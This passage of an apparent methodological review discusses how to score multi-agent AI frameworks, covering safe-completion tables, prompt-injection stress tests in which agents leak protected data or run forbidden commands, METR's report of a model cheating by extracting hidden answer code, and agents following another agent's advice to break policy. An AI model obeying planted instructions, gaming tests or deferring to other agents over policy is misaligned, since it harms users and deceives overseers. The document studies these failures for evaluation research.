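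Reporting only completion is no better. In *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), GPT-5 reread τ-bench attempts by three models and found violations in 27% to 78% of the attempts that the benchmark had passed. Removing these "corrupt successes" changed the ranking of the models. It also reduced the share of tasks passed on all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%, depending on the model and domain. The paper defines violations broadly, counting unanswered questions and misquoted policies as well as forbidden actions, and GPT-5 was one of the three models it was judging. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a completion rate clearly can include a lot of rule-breaking.

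### The four-cell table

The full result is a four-cell table that counts attempts by whether they complete the task and whether they contain a violation. One cell gives the number of safe completions, which are attempts that complete the task without a violation.

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a table for four agent harnesses (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), each running five models. Every harness-model combination attempted the same 328 cases once, for 6,560 attempts in total, with separate checks for completion and safety.

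| | No violation | Violation | No safety verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1,794 | 4,344 | 11 |
| Not completed | 177 | 117 | 117 |

The agents completed 93.7% of their tasks and committed a violation in 68.0% of attempts. The safe completion rate was only 27.3%. Of the attempts with a violation, 97% still completed the task.

The third column is needed because 128 attempts left too little evidence for a verdict, usually after the export of the agent's files failed. Reconstructing the table from the paper's overall percentages by subtraction puts all 128 in the "no violation" column, giving 1,805 clean completions and 294 clean failures. This makes harnesses with more missing records look safer. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, OpenClaw and Claude Code each had 152 violations, but OpenClaw had 9 attempts without a verdict and Claude Code had 22.

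Every case contains an attack, so the 68.0% doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in everyday work. Zhou and colleagues built the cases from 76 ordinary office tasks, planting a malicious instruction in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's stored memory or an outside tool service. They wrote each instruction to suit the task, placed it where the agent was likely to find it, and added no safety warning or defence.

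In one task, for example, a logistics manager wants four policy files combined into a staff manual. One of the nine cases built from this task adds a memo falsely attributed to the personnel department and a table of invented personal data. The agent commits a violation if it copies protected data into the manual or emails it out. In some other cases, an attempt at a forbidden command counts as a violation even if the system blocks it.

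A safe completion rate is only as strict as its check for completion. The manual, for example, counts as complete if a nonempty document exists in the right place, whatever it contains. Other tasks have stricter checks.

### What the table changes in a comparison

The same study includes a direct comparison of harnesses. The table below shows their results with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Harness | Completed | Attempts with a violation | Safe completions |
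|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 98.5% | 89.6% | about 10% |
| OpenClaw | 97.3% | 77.4% | 19–22% |
| Codex | 96.6% | 89.9% | 6–9% |
| Claude Code | 94.5% | 76.5% | 14–20% |

Hermes has the highest completion rate but only about half as many safe completions as OpenClaw. No harness was safest with all five models. Each case was run only once, and the 328 cases aren't independent because they come from 76 tasks, so small differences in the table mean little. The results apply to the harnesses as shipped, with their own prompts and permission settings.

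The last column gives ranges because separate totals for completions and violations don't show how much the two overlap. OpenClaw completed 319 of the 328 cases, and 256 attempts either contained a violation or had no verdict. The other 72 attempts had a clean verdict, and at most 9 of those were incomplete, so between 63 and 72 attempts were safe completions.

The overlap matters in the invented comparison as well. The three-agent framework completed 62 of 100 tasks and deleted backups in three attempts, while the single agent completed 57 and deleted backups in five. The framework therefore had between 59 and 62 safe completions, and the single agent had between 52 and 57. Its lead could be anything from 2 tasks to 10. Suppose all three of the framework's violations happened in attempts that completed the task, but only one of the single agent's five did. The full results would be:

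| | Three-agent framework | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 59 | 56 |
| Completed, violation | 3 | 1 |
| Not completed, no violation | 38 | 39 |
| Not completed, violation | 0 | 4 |

The framework's lead shrinks from five tasks to three, even though it had fewer violations than the single agent.

A violation rate also needs a clear denominator. In AgentS4D, 543 of the clean attempts have no confirmed contact with the planted instruction, often because the agent never opened the file or page that contained it. The paper's second measure excludes these attempts, which raises the overall violation rate from 68.0% to 75.8%. The rate over all attempts suits a buyer, who may not care why a framework avoided an attack. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent resists attacks needs the rate among attempts with confirmed contact.

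### Choosing a summary

The full table is the best thing to publish, because readers can calculate the other summaries from it. But it doesn't show which framework is best overall, and authors can draw attention to whichever cell suits them, so most comparisons need a summary measure too.

A good way to test a measure is to work out how it scores a system nobody would want. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label recorded attempts as safe or unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The next table applies the same test to three ways of combining completion and safety. The weighted score is the average of the completion rate and the share of attempts without a violation. The hasty agent commits violations only in tasks it completes.

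| Invented agent | Completes | Breaks a rule | Safe completion | Meets a 1% violation limit | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 50% |
| Reckless | 100% | 100% | 0% | No | 50% |
| Cautious | 60% | 0% | 60% | Yes | 80% |
| Hasty | 90% | 30% | 60% | No | 80% |

The main advantage of safe completion is that it gives no credit to the two useless agents. It also gives each attempt a pass or a fail, so researchers can compare two frameworks task by task with the usual paired tests. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) introduced an early version called "completion under policy". On that benchmark, three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy.

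Safe completion treats every other outcome as equally bad. The cautious and hasty agents both score 60%, although the cautious one stops when it can't proceed and the hasty one breaks a rule in nearly a third of attempts. Banerjee and colleagues' strict pass mark has the same problem, because it doesn't separate attempts that broke a rule from those that failed for another reason. A developer would need to fix these two kinds of failure differently.

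Safe completion also depends on how many policies apply to a task. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, completion under policy was 18.2% with one policy and 7.1% with five or more. Safe completion rates from benchmarks with different numbers of policies per task are therefore not comparable.

With a violation limit, the evaluator first excludes any framework whose violation rate is above the limit, then ranks the rest by completion. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a constraint so that completing more tasks cannot make up for serious harm. The ranking by completion is necessary because an agent that does nothing meets every limit.

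The drawback is that a small difference near the limit can decide whether a framework passes. With a limit of 2%, a framework at 1.9% passes and one at 2.1% fails, even if the difference is due to chance. The limit also has to suit the test. The lowest violation rate of any combination in AgentS4D was 46%, so a limit of 5% would exclude all 20. Researchers need to set the limit before they see the results, or they can choose one that only their own framework meets.

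A weighted score allows trade-offs between violations and task completion, which buyers do make. A company might accept an occasional misplaced file in return for much more finished work. If it knows how much finished work would make up for each kind of violation, a weighted score reflects its decision better than a strict limit would. But the weights are usually guesses, and if completion and violations are weighted equally, an agent that does nothing gets half marks because it commits no violations.

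Weights can also be hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues rank their 20 combinations on completion and on violations (leaving out attempts with no confirmed contact), then add the two ranks. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes fourth, with 97.3% completion and violations in 82.7% of the attempts counted. OpenClaw with MiniMax-M3 comes sixth, with 91.8% and 61.4%. In this ranking, a lead of less than 6 percentage points in completion outweighs 21 more points of violations. Adding a third system can also change the order of two others.

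The paper also plots a Pareto frontier, which doesn't require weights. Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is on the frontier because it has the highest completion rate, although it broke a rule in 91% of the attempts counted. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't show that a system is safe enough to use.

For most comparisons, it is reasonable to publish the full table, rank the frameworks by safe completion and set a separate limit for severe violations. Without the limit, a framework that commits severe violations could still rank first by completing enough other tasks safely.

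### When breaking the rules produces the success

Some attempts succeed because of a violation, and the scoring rule can then matter more than anything else in the evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

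| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. As The Decoder points out, the choice also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol falls somewhat below or far above Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Mythos figure is itself uncertain, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

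Counting cheating as failure applies the same rule as safe completion. It measures what the model achieved without cheating, which is what a user needs to know. It may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting cheating as success has a worse problem, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

Discarding the attempts in which an agent cheated biases the results. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the 30 tasks gives 50 out of 70, or 71%. If the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks, the remaining 70 are also easier on average than the original 100. METR had this problem when discarding attempts left it with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

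Discarding runs in which the model cheated would also leave each framework with a different set of tasks. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore cheat on different tasks in two frameworks, and the framework in which it cheated on more of the hard tasks would benefit from having those runs discarded.

### When a test finds no violations

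In the invented comparison, neither system broke a rule stated in the task instructions. That doesn't show that either system's violation rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

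For 100 attempts, this upper bound is 2.95%. A framework that breaks a rule in about 3 of every 100 attempts could therefore complete the invented test without a violation. A company that runs the framework 10,000 times a month might see almost 300 violations in that time.

It takes 299 attempts without a violation to bring the bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. A team therefore can't use a benchmark of 100 tasks to show that a framework meets a 1% limit, even if the framework commits no violations.

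The attempts also have to be independent, and each must give the agent a chance to break the rule. If the agent attempts each of 20 tasks five times but always behaves the same way on a given task, the 100 attempts give only 20 independent results, and the bound rises to 14%. If only 40 of 100 tasks involve a backup, finding no deletions shows only that the agent deletes backups in less than about 7% of the tasks where it could.

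Comparing two rare rates is harder still. If two equally safe frameworks break a rule in three tasks between them, all three violations will come from the same framework a quarter of the time.

Researchers can learn more about violations from the same number of attempts by choosing tasks that are likely to lead the agent to break a rule, as AgentS4D does. The results are useful for comparing frameworks on such tasks, but they don't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. A team that wants both measurements needs two sets of tasks and has to report the results separately.

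### How messages between agents affect violations

In a team, one agent's advice may lead another to break a rule. Comparing a team with a single agent can't isolate this effect, because the two also differ in roles, context and number of model calls. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) kept the team the same and changed only whether its last agent received a message.

In the main experiment, two specialists and a coordinator work on a task and write a recommendation for a fourth agent, the executor. The experiment runs this upstream work once and freezes it. The executor then receives the real message, no message, or a placebo with the same format but no useful content. It chooses one of three scripts: check the required conditions and then act, act directly, or do nothing.

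Every task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether a manager has approved a payment. The executor's chosen script runs in both versions. Acting directly breaks the policy only if the approval is missing. Code determines the outcome from the resulting records, without a judge model.

Zhu ran 48 pairs of tasks with four models, five times each, which gives 960 comparisons:

| Message to the executor | Violations when a condition is missing | Success in the harmless version |
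|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

The real message raised violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo (95% interval 13.1 to 19.5). Since the upstream work was identical, the difference must come from what the message contained. But the executor also completed far more harmless tasks when it had the message. The violation rate without a message was low partly because the executor often did nothing.

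A follow-up with 959 of the frozen recommendations shows what the executor chose. Its replacement message was neutral text with the same number of words.

| Executor's choice | Real message | Neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then act | 702 | 606 |
| Act directly | 218 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 39 | 293 |

The real message made the executor much more likely to act, both safely and unsafely. When a condition was missing, safe completions rose from 63.2% to 73.2% and violations rose from 6.3% to 22.7%. Ranking by safe completion would favor the real message, but a violation limit of 10% would rule it out.

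A weighted comparison depends on how often a condition is missing. When a condition is always missing, the real message brings 96 more safe completions and 158 more violations, so it is worth sending only if the harm of a violation is less than about 0.6 times the value of a completion. In the harmless version, the message brings 254 more completions. If a condition were missing in only one task out of ten, the message would bring about 15 extra completions for each extra violation. This is one more reason not to treat violation rates from a stress test as everyday frequencies.

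The effect depended almost entirely on the advice. When the coordinator recommended checking first, the executor never broke the policy in 713 cases, compared with 39 violations when it got neutral text instead. When the coordinator recommended acting directly, the executor broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 with neutral text. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly, and its messages didn't raise violations. Qwen3 Next recommended it in 78 of 240 cases, and its messages raised violations by almost 32 points. Each model wrote the advice that its own executor read, so the experiment can't separate a model's tendency to give bad advice from its tendency to follow it.

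Two simple safeguards reduced both violations and success on harmless tasks. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence without authority lowered violations by 9.4 points and success by 17.7. Telling it to check the required conditions before acting lowered both by 8.9 points. Reporting only the fall in violations would leave out the fall in success. Zhu designed the follow-up and the safeguard tests after seeing earlier results, so their results need confirmation on new tasks.

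Messages instead improved safety when the executor needed information that only another agent had. In 12 more pairs of tasks, the executor couldn't look up the required condition unless the message told it where to look. With the real message, it completed the task safely in 88.7% of attempts, compared with 14.6% without a message. Violations fell from 10.0% to zero.

Zhu built this dependence into the tasks, so the large benefit isn't surprising and mainly confirms that the method can detect a helpful message. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all 240 attempts were independent, it would put the true rate below about 1.2%. If repeated attempts at the same pair always went the same way, there would be only 12 independent results, and the bound would be 22%.

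All the tasks are synthetic, and no human reviewers checked whether the scenarios and policies were realistic. The executor chooses once from three options and can't revise its choice after seeing the result. In a longer task, an agent might notice a missing approval halfway through, or might pass bad advice on to others. The 21.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often real teams break rules. The experiment is good evidence that a message can cause a violation, and that suppressing messages to prevent violations can stop the agent from completing its task.

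### Equal permissions and chances to act

Zhu also compared the team with a single agent that got four passes at the task and one final action. The single agent had the team's combined context and permissions and the same number of model calls, two conditions that comparisons of violation rates can easily fail to match. It broke the policy in 0.7% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for the team, and succeeded on 93.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 96.5% for the team. Zhu doesn't conclude that teams are less safe, because the single agent received no separate recommendation and the two systems organised their information differently.

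The first is permission. A single agent that can't delete files will never delete a backup, however careless it is. For the design question, the single agent should therefore have every permission that any team member has. A team may give its payment tool to only one member, and the comparison can keep that restriction because it is part of the team's design. The single agent must still be able to make payments, since the team as a whole can.

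The second is the number of chances to act. If each of four agents takes one action with an independent 2% chance of breaking a rule, the team breaks at least one rule in nearly 8% of attempts, compared with 2% for a single agent that takes one such action. The team would look four times as dangerous even though each of its actions was just as safe. Equalising the chances means giving both systems the same limit on actions that can change something outside the system. An agent that takes fewer actions than the limit allows should get credit for that.

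When comparing products, the evaluator should keep each product's default permissions and limits. A product that asks for confirmation before every deletion is safer in this respect. But the result wouldn't show that its arrangement of agents is safer, since a developer could add the same confirmation step to the other product.

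## How far can authors' results for their own framework be trusted?

The people who choose the baseline, the number of runs and the safety rules have usually built one of the frameworks being compared. They have spent months finding and fixing its faults, and they want it to win. Their results may still be right, but their mistakes will tend to favour their own framework, and repeating the comparison many times doesn't remove that bias.

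### How an honest team can favour its own system

The most common cause is probably unequal tuning. In the household-task experiment by Dylan and colleagues, a prompt search alone raised the single agent's success rate by almost 10 percentage points. Tuning only one of two equally good systems could therefore produce a lead twice as large as the five-task lead in the invented comparison. Developers are also more likely to find bugs in their own system, because a low score for it surprises them and they look for a fault. They expect a rival to score low, so they are less likely to look for a fault there.

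Authors tend to choose tasks that suit their framework. A team that builds software for searching many documents will naturally test it on document searches. The result may well hold for that kind of work, but the paper's conclusion often covers agents in general.

The competing frameworks in a comparison can also be out of date. A team may install one in the first month of a project and publish a year later, after its developers have released several new versions. Copying a competing framework's score from an old paper is worse, because that score may also come from an older model.

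Developers also tend to stop developing their framework and write up the results once it is ahead. The lead is then partly due to luck, as it is when they publish the best of several runs.

Published results can mislead readers if teams publish only their wins, even if every team is careful. Suppose 100 teams each build a framework, and 10 of the frameworks really are better than the baseline. Each team's test has a 50% chance of detecting a real advantage and a 2.5% chance of finding an advantage that doesn't exist. On average, that gives five real wins and about two false ones, so almost a third of the published wins are false. If the tests are small and detect only one real advantage in five, more than half are false.

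None of this is fraud, which means inventing or altering results, or deliberately hiding something that would change the conclusion. The two problems need different checks. Comparing the logs with the published totals may expose invented numbers, but it won't reveal that a baseline was untuned if the authors recorded its results honestly.

### What other fields found first

Statisticians described these biases well before language-model agents existed. In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics* (2010), Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues took a new classification method they knew performed poorly and showed how to make it look better than established ones. They used practices that could each pass for ordinary research, choosing favourable datasets, settings and competitors and, above all, trying many variants of the new method and reporting the best.

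*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) proposes neutral comparison studies as a remedy and defines them by three conditions. The study's main purpose is the comparison itself, so it doesn't introduce a new method. Its authors are reasonably neutral, which includes being about equally familiar with all the methods. They choose the methods, datasets and measures on rational grounds.

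Machine-learning researchers then found that some new methods lost their lead once the baselines were tuned. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned several designs automatically and found that a standard 1990s network beat newer ones that had supposedly overtaken it. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 recommendation algorithms from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those.

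These earlier results concern small networks and recommendation software, but the same thing has since happened with agents. In the HumanEval experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, for example, simple retrying did about as well as elaborate agents.

### One framework in two studies

The most direct way to measure the bias is to compare authors' results for their framework with later results for the same framework. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists 15 named frameworks but had extracted the original claim for only one, MAS-Orchestra, by Ke and colleagues. In MAS-Orchestra, a model trained by trial and error decides how to divide a task among other agents. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, later tested MAS-Orchestra and five other frameworks that design their own teams of agents. They ran each framework three times, or once with the expensive Gemini 2.5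 Pro, and compared its results with those of a vote over five attempts.

| | Original paper | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5 | 14 |
| Average difference from one attempt | +12.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Average difference from a vote | +8.9 points | −2.4 points |
| Wins against the vote | 5 | 3 |
| Wins clearly beyond chance | 2 | 1 |
| Losses clearly beyond chance | 0 | 2 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the fall into two parts:

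$$\underbrace{12.5 - (-2.4)}_{14.9} = \underbrace{(12.5 - 1.2)}_{11.3} + \underbrace{(1.2 - (-2.4))}_{3.6}$$

The 3.6 points come from using a vote instead of a single attempt as the baseline. The other 11.3 come from everything else that differed between the studies. PACE calls this part the "allegiance" term, but it also includes differences in tasks and models. The original paper used competition mathematics, science questions and two fact-search tests. The later study also used the science questions and one of the search tests, but added harder mathematics, software repair and a new financial benchmark. A method could do well on the first set and badly on the second even if its authors were unbiased.

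The later study isn't independent, because four people worked on both papers, including Ke, who led the second project. That overlap makes some explanations less likely, since the team knew how to run MAS-Orchestra properly and had no obvious reason to harm its reputation.

The later baseline also slightly favored the single agent. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the published baseline is the best score across several entries instead of an average. Taking the best of six entries would raise the score of a five-attempt vote by about 0.57 times the standard deviation of a single attempt's score. If that standard deviation were 3 points, the baseline would be about 1.7 points too high. This could explain most of MAS-Orchestra's 2.4-point deficit, but only a small part of its 11.3-point fall.

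The rivals' results also differed between the two studies. In the original paper, a competitor called MaAS scored about 19 points below the vote on three benchmarks (calculated from the averages in PACE). In the later study it was only 2.5 points below, almost level with MAS-Orchestra. MaAS may have done worse in the original paper because a competitor tested it. However, Ke and colleagues didn't make every rival look worse, since AFlow did better in their paper (about 3 points above the vote) than in the later study (6.3 below). Averages over three or five benchmarks can also easily vary by this much.

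Every framework that PACE lists averages below the sampled baseline in studies other than the one that introduced it. The deficits run from 1.4 points for DyLAN to 21 points for ToolOrchestra. These figures compare the frameworks with a stronger baseline, but without the original claims they can't be used to measure how much the authors overestimated their own frameworks.

ToolOrchestra's result also shows why an outside evaluator may not be neutral. PACE classifies the result as independent because Ke and colleagues did not build ToolOrchestra. But they reported it in the paper that introduced their own competing system, MAS-Orchestra.

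*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) tracked a larger group of methods, all for processing genetic measurements. The methods tended to rank higher in the papers that introduced them than in later papers. One reversal in agent research is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it is consistent with this finding from bioinformatics.

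### AgentForge: many trials on four tasks

In *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) compare their framework, AgentForge, with LangChain, AutoGPT and programs that call the model directly. Their comparison is more careful than those in most papers on frameworks. All four systems used the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o-mini. The team ran each task 50 times per framework, spread over two weeks, and corrected its significance tests for multiple comparisons.

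| Task | AgentForge | LangChain | AutoGPT | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and summarise news | 87.3% | 89.2% | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| Analyse a dataset | 91.2% | 92.5% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Monitor and summarise new papers | 85.5% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| Write a blog post from an outline | 93.8% | 94.1% | 82.3% | 85.0% |

LangChain completed more attempts than AgentForge on all four tasks, and Jafari and colleagues report this openly. They explain that LangChain recovers better from errors, which fits their finding that more than half of AgentForge's failures on the news task came from changed websites and rate limits. In the abstract, they give AgentForge's rates on two tasks and call them competitive, but leave out LangChain's higher rates.

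The correction for multiple comparisons helps AgentForge on two tasks where the rival was ahead. The *p*-values were 0.04 and 0.02, both above the corrected limit of 0.0125, so both results counted as "no significant difference". A stricter limit guards against false claims of a win, but it also makes it easier to claim that two systems are about equal.

The trials can't show that the two frameworks perform equally well. If each of 50 attempts passes or fails, a rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rate on the news task runs from about 15 percentage points in LangChain's favour to 11 in AgentForge's. The paper's own intervals are much narrower, and they are hard to interpret because a completion rate from 50 pass-or-fail attempts has to be a multiple of 2%, which rules out the reported 87.3%. Either the team averaged some other score or it counted the attempts differently.

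Jafari and colleagues designed all four tasks around AgentForge's intended uses, a problem that more repeats would not have fixed. The tasks need web scraping, data analysis, feed monitoring and text generation, and AgentForge's six built-in components include all of these.

This matters most for the paper's main claim, that AgentForge cuts development time by 62% compared with LangChain. The claim comes from a study in which the team randomly assigned 250 programmers to one of the four approaches and gave them 30 minutes of training. Random assignment is a strength, but programmers could complete these tasks largely with ready-made AgentForge components, so the study is weak evidence for tasks that need new ones. The paper is also inconsistent about group size. Dividing 250 people among four approaches gives about 62 each, but a caption gives 250 per framework.

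The study may also have used weak versions of the competing systems. It tested LangChain 0.1.0, released in January 2024, about two years before the paper. The direct programs failed in up to 35% of attempts with the same model, which suggests that a few lines of error handling could have improved them. The results suggest that AgentForge is probably quick to use for the jobs it was designed for, but it showed no advantage over an old version of LangChain in completing them.

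### BAMAS: the same models, but different freedom

*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for assembling a team of agents within a budget. An optimisation program picks the strongest set of at least two models that the budget allows. A trained selector then chooses how they work together, for example in a chain or with one model criticising the others. The paper compares this method with AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev.

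The authors limited every system to two models, the stronger DeepSeek-V3 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. They ran each rival with each model separately and reported cost next to accuracy. They also included a simple baseline of their own, a fixed chain of identical agents. The table shows results on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs), with costs per 1,000 tasks. In it, the rivals and the chain use DeepSeek-V3.

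| System | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K cost | MBPP accuracy | MBPP cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 95.4% | $1.43 | 80.8% | $2.66 |
| MetaGPT | 93.5% | $3.24 | 82.2% | $3.74 |
| ChatDev | 95.0% | $2.73 | 81.2% | $3.64 |
| Chain of two agents | 95.1% | $0.62 | 80.8% | $1.04 |
| BAMAS, most accurate setting | 95.3% | $0.54 | 82.6% | $0.53 |

Yang and colleagues report that BAMAS cuts costs by up to 86%. That figure comes from a comparison with MetaGPT, the most expensive system on MBPP. Compared with a two-agent chain, BAMAS saves about 49% on MBPP. On GSM8K, the reported saving of 62% over AutoGen falls to 12% against the two-agent chain, which answered about three fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly than BAMAS. The paper instead compares BAMAS with a six-agent chain, which costs $1.65, because that chain exactly matched BAMAS's best accuracy.

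At the smallest budget on GSM8K, the simple chain of two GPT-4.1 nano agents scored 89.7% and BAMAS scored 87.9%, at almost the same cost. All these numbers are in the paper's tables, so the authors hid nothing, but they chose the comparison that best displayed their method, as authors nearly always do.

All the frameworks were limited to the same two models, but BAMAS could mix them within a team, while each rival had to use one throughout. A developer can give different agents in AutoGen different models, so a version set up by hand might have saved money too. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the researchers ran the rivals only with the cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, to reduce expenses, while BAMAS could still use both. BAMAS scored 81.2% and AutoGen 77.6%. On the other two benchmarks, switching AutoGen to the stronger model raised its accuracy by 6 and 9 points, so the stronger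 model alone could explain BAMAS's 3.6-point lead on MATH.

BAMAS was also trained on the benchmarks' training examples, using 1,000 each from GSM8K and MATH and 374 from MBPP. This is legitimate because the test questions were separate. But the paper describes no similar tuning of the systems it was compared with, and its cost figures include running the tasks but not the training. A company with a few thousand tasks might spend more on training the selector than it would save by using it.

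Every system in the comparison had at least two agents, so the results don't show whether a single call to DeepSeek-V3 would have been as accurate as any of them and cheaper. The paper also reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so BAMAS's lead over MetaGPT on MBPP, which is two tasks out of 500, could be noise. The large cost differences between BAMAS and the three named rivals are unlikely to be noise and are the paper's most reliable finding, but this finding doesn't show that the trained selector caused them.

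### Choosing what to submit

Developers can still influence their results on a public leaderboard, where somebody else runs the test, because they decide what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous replies from two language models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

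If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would still be about two standard deviations above their average. A company that published only that score would have an advantage over one that submitted once. The study concerns models, but any agent leaderboard that lets developers withdraw disappointing entries has the same weakness. Operators can reduce it by limiting the number of entries and publishing every score, including those of withdrawn entries.

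### Outsiders make mistakes too

Authors usually know best how to run their own framework. They know which settings matter and when an odd result means something is broken. That knowledge might have saved AutoGen's unfinished run in the study of 22 frameworks. Jwalapuram and colleagues left one model out of their software tests because it kept formatting its code changes incorrectly. That was reasonable, but someone with a stake in the result might have fixed the format.

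Independent evaluators also have interests, since a paper that overturns a popular belief gets more attention than one that confirms it. Jwalapuram and colleagues write that automated teams often cost about ten times as much as voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates a median of 1.6 times from the costs of answering the tasks in their table. The figures may differ partly because the first includes the cost of searching for a design. Jwalapuram and colleagues also describe voting as consistently better, but voting and the automated teams had equal averages on the hardest mathematics benchmark.

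The same paper also introduces SMFR, a benchmark created to check whether using several agents could ever help. In it, an agent looks up share prices and works out which investor reached a target first. The researchers then built a team of agents for exactly that kind of problem, with ordinary code assigning the work and making the final comparison. This expert system beat both baselines with all three models tested, which shows that a well-designed team can succeed on the benchmark. But the same people wrote the tasks and the winning system, so its lead deserves the same caution as AgentForge's development times.

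Authors' and outsiders' results are both useful if readers remember that they measure different things. Authors' results are often closer to what a framework can do when experts use it on work that suits it, while outsiders' results are often closer to what a new customer will get. A large gap between the two matters to buyers because it may mean that the authors were biased, that the outsiders made a mistake or that the framework is hard to set up.

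### What each remedy can fix

Publishing code and trajectories is the easiest precaution. Other researchers can then check the grader, look for broken rules and recalculate the results without the excluded runs. BAMAS's code and data are public, and Jafari and colleagues name the exact version of their code. But a released log covers only the runs that somebody made and kept, so readers can't tell from it how the baseline would have done with a better prompt.

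Authors can also fix the baseline, tasks, measure and number of runs before the first test, so that they can't choose among these after seeing the results. This plan has to be public, or have a date that others can verify. For the experiment in PACE, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan before analysing any outcome but did not register it publicly, and labels what was added later. A plan fixed in advance can still contain a weak baseline, which makes the comparison unfair even if the authors follow the plan.

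Giving both systems the same tuning budget addresses that problem directly, preferably by running the same automatic prompt search on each. An automatic search is easier to equalise than human effort, because developers bring months of experience with their own design to every trial. If the framework's team can't tune the baseline as much as its own system, it can at least report how many versions of each it tried.

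It would be better still to let the rivals' developers configure their own systems. An organiser gives every team the same practice tasks, budget and deadline, then runs the entries. No team can complain that a competitor misused its software. But simple baselines, such as a plain loop that retries failed attempts, have no developer with a stake in the results, so the organiser has to appoint someone to tune them.

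Hidden tasks prevent teams from fitting their systems to the test. SMFR partly does this by generating new problems from real share prices, so models can't have memorised the answers. Hidden tasks don't help if they are all of a type that suits one framework, and they become less useful over time because a team learns a little about them from each score it receives.

The strongest check is a rerun by people who can run all the systems well and have no stake in any of them. It is also the slowest and most expensive check, and the frameworks may have changed by the time the results appear. As a sensible compromise, the authors could supply their preferred configuration, and outsiders could tune the baseline and run both on fresh tasks. Rerunning even a fifth of the tasks would expose a large error.

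### Two checklists

Several groups have turned such advice into checklists. PACE's has seven items, which ask authors to report:

1. which type of baseline the system faced, and which resources the two had in equal amounts;
2. all six of PACE's resources for both systems, and whether each was controlled, roughly matched, unmatched or unreported;
3. the tokens in every call, including system prompts and repeated histories;
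4. whether the comparison meets the directional rule for the claim they make;
5. the difference from the single-agent results at the same cost, with a 95% interval;
6. how information was divided among the agents, whether both systems had the same tools and checkers, which models and random seeds the team used, and the result for every task;
7. the computation spent searching for a design, including designs that failed.

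Authors must leave an unmeasured item blank instead of estimating it. The last item is the most relevant to authors' bias, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi requires it only at the strictest of three reporting levels. BAMAS would have difficulty meeting the first and last items, because it has no single-agent baseline and its cost figures leave out training. None of the seven items covers the effort spent tuning the baseline or who chose the tasks, so a comparison could be biased even if its authors reported every item.

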